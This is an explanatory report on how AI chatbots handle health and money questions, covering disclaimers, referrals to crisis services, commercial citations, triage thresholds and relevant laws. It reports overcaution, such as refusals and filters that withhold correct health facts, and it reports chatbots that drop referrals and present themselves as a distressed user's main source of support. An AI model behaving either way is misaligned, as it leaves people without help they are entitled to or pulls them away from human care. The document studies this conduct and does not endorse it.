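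Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, whether they would seek a second opinion after reading each of 15 short medical chats. Depending on the chat, between 50.4% and 88.7% said they would when there was a disclaimer, and between 40.9% and about 88% when there wasn't. The 88.7% was for a chat in which the chatbot told someone with heartburn to "just ignore it" and then added a disclaimer. Since 76.5% of participants thought that advice was inaccurate, it probably led more of them to want a second opinion than the disclaimer did.

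Evidence on financial disclaimers is weaker still. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages on finance, health and AI, with a disclaimer in one of three positions or none. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. However, people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 among those who saw one in bold type, so the ratings can't be a good measure of influence. Some participants took the AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the text more.

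None of these studies observed people acting on a real problem with their health or money.

### What a refusal leaves undone

A refusal makes sense when the information itself is dangerous, such as a lethal dose. For most questions about health or money, the danger is a wrong answer, and refusing withholds the right answers too. Filters that block basic facts about sexual health keep correct answers from teenagers in this way. A user who is refused still has the problem and may take it to a worse source.

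Many refusals end with general advice to seek professional help, which can also go badly. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who felt "infantilized" when a chatbot told him to see a doctor, because he already knew he could. Another worried that calling 988, the American suicide and crisis line, could lead to a police welfare check. Mental health professionals in the study generally wanted chatbots to send people to human care, but recognised that someone in distress might experience this as abandonment. They suggested acknowledging the person's feelings first.

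### What makes a referral good

A good referral suits the problem and its urgency, and names a service that exists in the user's country and that they can reach. "See your GP" is poor advice for the woman with the headache, because the surgery is closed on Sunday and she can't safely wait until Monday. "Speak to a financial adviser" is little use to someone with £3,000 of card debt, who can't afford one and could get free help from a debt charity.

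Chatbots differ in which service they recommend. For *Please Reach Out* (2026), Benson, Bhatia and colleagues wrote 840 short messages describing 42 symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity, from none to severe, and sent them to eight models, mostly small ones. All the models referred people much more often for a mild symptom than for none, but more severe symptoms didn't always lead to more referrals. The models more often recommended a doctor for physical symptoms, such as a pounding heart, and a mental health professional or a helpline for emotional ones.

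When a message hinted at suicidal thoughts, GPT-5-Mini always suggested a helpline but rarely mentioned a mental health professional. Llama-3.1-8B suggested a professional more often than a helpline. Either referral can be reasonable, but a person can reach a helpline the same night and may have to wait to see a therapist.

Nearly all the helplines were in the United States, England, Canada or Australia, so users elsewhere were often given numbers for the wrong country, although the models sometimes asked where the user was. Someone who is panicking may also miss the numbers, because the first one came, on average, 66% of the way through the reply. Gemma-3-12B wrote an average of 885 words before it.

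Most models made less than half as many referrals when Benson and colleagues told them to play a fictional character. A teenager who confides in a role-playing chatbot may be less likely to hear about a helpline than one who types the same words to a chatbot that isn't playing a character.

### Crisis messages in ChatGPT Health

ChatGPT Health can display a "Help is available" banner that links to 988. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the banner with seven cases of suicidal thoughts, each written with and without test results. They sent each of the 14 vignettes 16 times. The banner appeared for only four vignettes and never appeared in the 160 replies to the other ten.

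One case concerned a 27-year-old who had thought about a method of suicide. When the message contained only symptoms, the banner appeared in all 16 replies. It appeared in none of the 16 replies when the message also gave normal blood test results, even though such results don't make someone with suicidal thoughts safer.

A senior researcher on the study, quoted by Mount Sinai, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", because they appeared more reliably for people who had not described a method. The counts are small, with the alert appearing for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind and three of the other eight. The evidence that the alert was unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that it appeared more often for lower-risk patients.

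In all 32 replies about the 27-year-old, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, even when the banner was missing. The study's physicians considered this advice acceptable, but without the banner, the patient had no link to someone who could talk that night.

### When the user declines help

By September 2026, chatbots almost always referred suicidal users to outside help right away. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply 99.7% of the time, and nearly all of those replies named a specific service.

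The simulated user then declined, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". If the chatbot still recommended outside help, the user declined again, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The table shows five of the 17 chatbots.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about the user's safety | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject |
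|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 97.4% | 78.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |

Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped sooner, although the change was tiny for the Claude models, which stopped almost immediately in both versions.

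Repeating a referral isn't always better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe, while Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral but asked about safety every time. Nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help. Suicide prevention training for laypeople teaches them to find out what is stopping the person from seeking help and to help remove that barrier. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about such barriers.

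The scripted user refused in the same words every time, and the models ran without the extra safety features that apps may add. The results therefore show how the models differ, but not exactly what a ChatGPT or Gemini user would see.

### Sources that sell the treatment

A chatbot can also steer people through the pages it cites. In the stem cell study from Simon Fraser University, researchers ran 540 queries from five cities, including London, New York and Toronto. The chatbots' replies contained 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments, 49.1% to research institutions, and 3.7% to governments and other public institutions.

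The share of links to such businesses was 53% for Meta's Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Such large differences on the same questions suggest that developers can avoid most of these links.

Of the links to businesses, 17.3% (about 200) led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that the questions never mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in more search results. There is no sign that anyone paid the chatbot companies for the links.

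The published summary counts the cited pages by who ran them and doesn't cover what the chatbots advised. For a parent who asks whether stem cells can help an autistic child, a cited link to a clinic can work like a referral, because the page may offer consultations. A label such as "this site sells the treatment" would give the parent a reason to look further.

### Missed emergencies and needless visits

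Chatbots also need a threshold for sending people to emergency care. Among the 15 chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested on psychiatric cases, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more. The chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency but used different thresholds between urgency levels.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a symptom and 20 of them have a true emergency. Under a cautious rule, the chatbot sends 19 of the 20 to hospital, along with 294 of the other 980. Under a relaxed rule, it sends 16 of the 20 and 49 of the others.

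| | Cautious rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 1 | 4 |
| Needless visits | 294 | 49 |
| Share of people sent who have an emergency | 6% | 25% |

The cautious rule catches three more emergencies and causes 245 more needless visits, or about 82 for each extra emergency. It is the better rule if missing an emergency does more harm than 82 needless visits. Most people would say that missing a bleed around the brain does more harm than that.

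The answer depends on access to care because a visit burdens some people more than others. Someone who lives near a free hospital loses an evening, while someone without insurance may get a bill that takes months to pay off, and someone in a remote area may lose a day's wages. Needless visits to a crowded emergency department also delay other patients' care. These burdens favour the relaxed rule. But a missed emergency is more dangerous for a person who lives far from a hospital, because she has less time to change her mind if she gets worse.

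If a nurse helpline were available, the chatbot could refer doubtful cases to it, and many of the 245 needless visits would become phone calls. Where there is no helpline, the chatbot can only recommend going to hospital or staying at home.

The example also assumes that everyone follows the advice, but too many false alarms can lead people to ignore it, which can cancel out the benefit of caution. Suppose people learn that 94% of the cautious chatbot's alarms are false, and only 70% of those it sends to hospital go, compared with 90% for the relaxed chatbot. The cautious chatbot would then get about 13 of the 20 emergencies to hospital, and the relaxed one about 14.

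Chatbots can sometimes avoid the trade-off between excess urgency and missed emergencies. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's cut-offs using one set of messages, its accuracy improved on a second set describing the same cases. It still recognised just as many emergencies, so some of the excess urgency had not made anyone safer. Asking one more question, such as how quickly a headache came on, can also separate cases that look the same at first.

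### Keeping a professional involved

Another option is to have a professional check the AI's work. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical products. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

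A hundred patients are enough to reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. If one prescription in 100 were wrong, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 contained no errors. The chance that the first 500 contained none would be under 1%. By the second stage, however, patients may have started the treatment before a doctor notices the mistake, which is a tolerable risk with acne cream but not with advice about a sudden headache.

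The usefulness of a doctor's review also depends on how carefully the doctor checks. The dermatology physicians who saw quoted extracts often abandoned correct answers when an extract seemed to support the model's wrong one.

In a true handover, a person takes over the conversation. OpenAI introduced a limited form of this in September 2025 with its parental controls for ChatGPT. If its software detects signs that a teenager is at risk of self-harm, trained staff review the case and can alert the parents. This works only if the parent and teenager have linked their accounts, and it involves a parent rather than a clinician. An alert could make matters worse for a teenager whose distress is caused by a parent. No published trial appears to compare handovers with ordinary referrals in a general-purpose chatbot.

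### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. New York introduced a similar duty for these operators in November 2025. Whether either law covers a general-purpose chatbot depends on how the chatbot behaves and how courts interpret the definition of a companion chatbot. According to Nepal and colleagues, current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when a user refuses a referral, and the chatbots in their audit differed most in how they responded to such refusals.

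The California law also requires operators who know that a user is under 18 to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. A child who gives a false age may get none of these protections.

California's Assembly Bill 489, also in force since January 2026, bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing their care or advice. An Illinois law from August 2025 goes further and bars companies from offering therapy through AI, although licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and some supporting tasks.

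A ban on false titles doesn't stop a chatbot from acting like a clinician, because the chatbot can suggest a diagnosis without calling itself a therapist. In the replies that Benson and colleagues checked by hand, the models suggested that the user might have a mental health condition 23.5% of the time.

### Whether people follow referrals

No published study appears to have tracked how many people contact a service after a chatbot refers them to it. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had used AI during a mental health crisis, comes closest. Of its respondents, 20% reported seeking professional care afterwards, 18% reported talking to a peer and 22% reported using a coping skill the chatbot had suggested. These figures are self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group, so some people may have sought care anyway.

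In 2025, Women on Web received about one request for abortion pills for every seven clicks on its link in ChatGPT. These records don't cover people who didn't click the link.

Older research suggests that many people don't follow referrals. Nepal and colleagues cite a trial in which only a minority of people who saw a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide called it. They also cite a review of programmes that encourage people to seek help for depression and anxiety. The programmes improved attitudes but, on average, did not improve behaviour.

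A helpline could count the calls that come from chatbot referrals by giving each chatbot its own phone number. Researchers could also have a chatbot give all users the number but ask only some of them what might stop them from calling, then compare how many in each group call.
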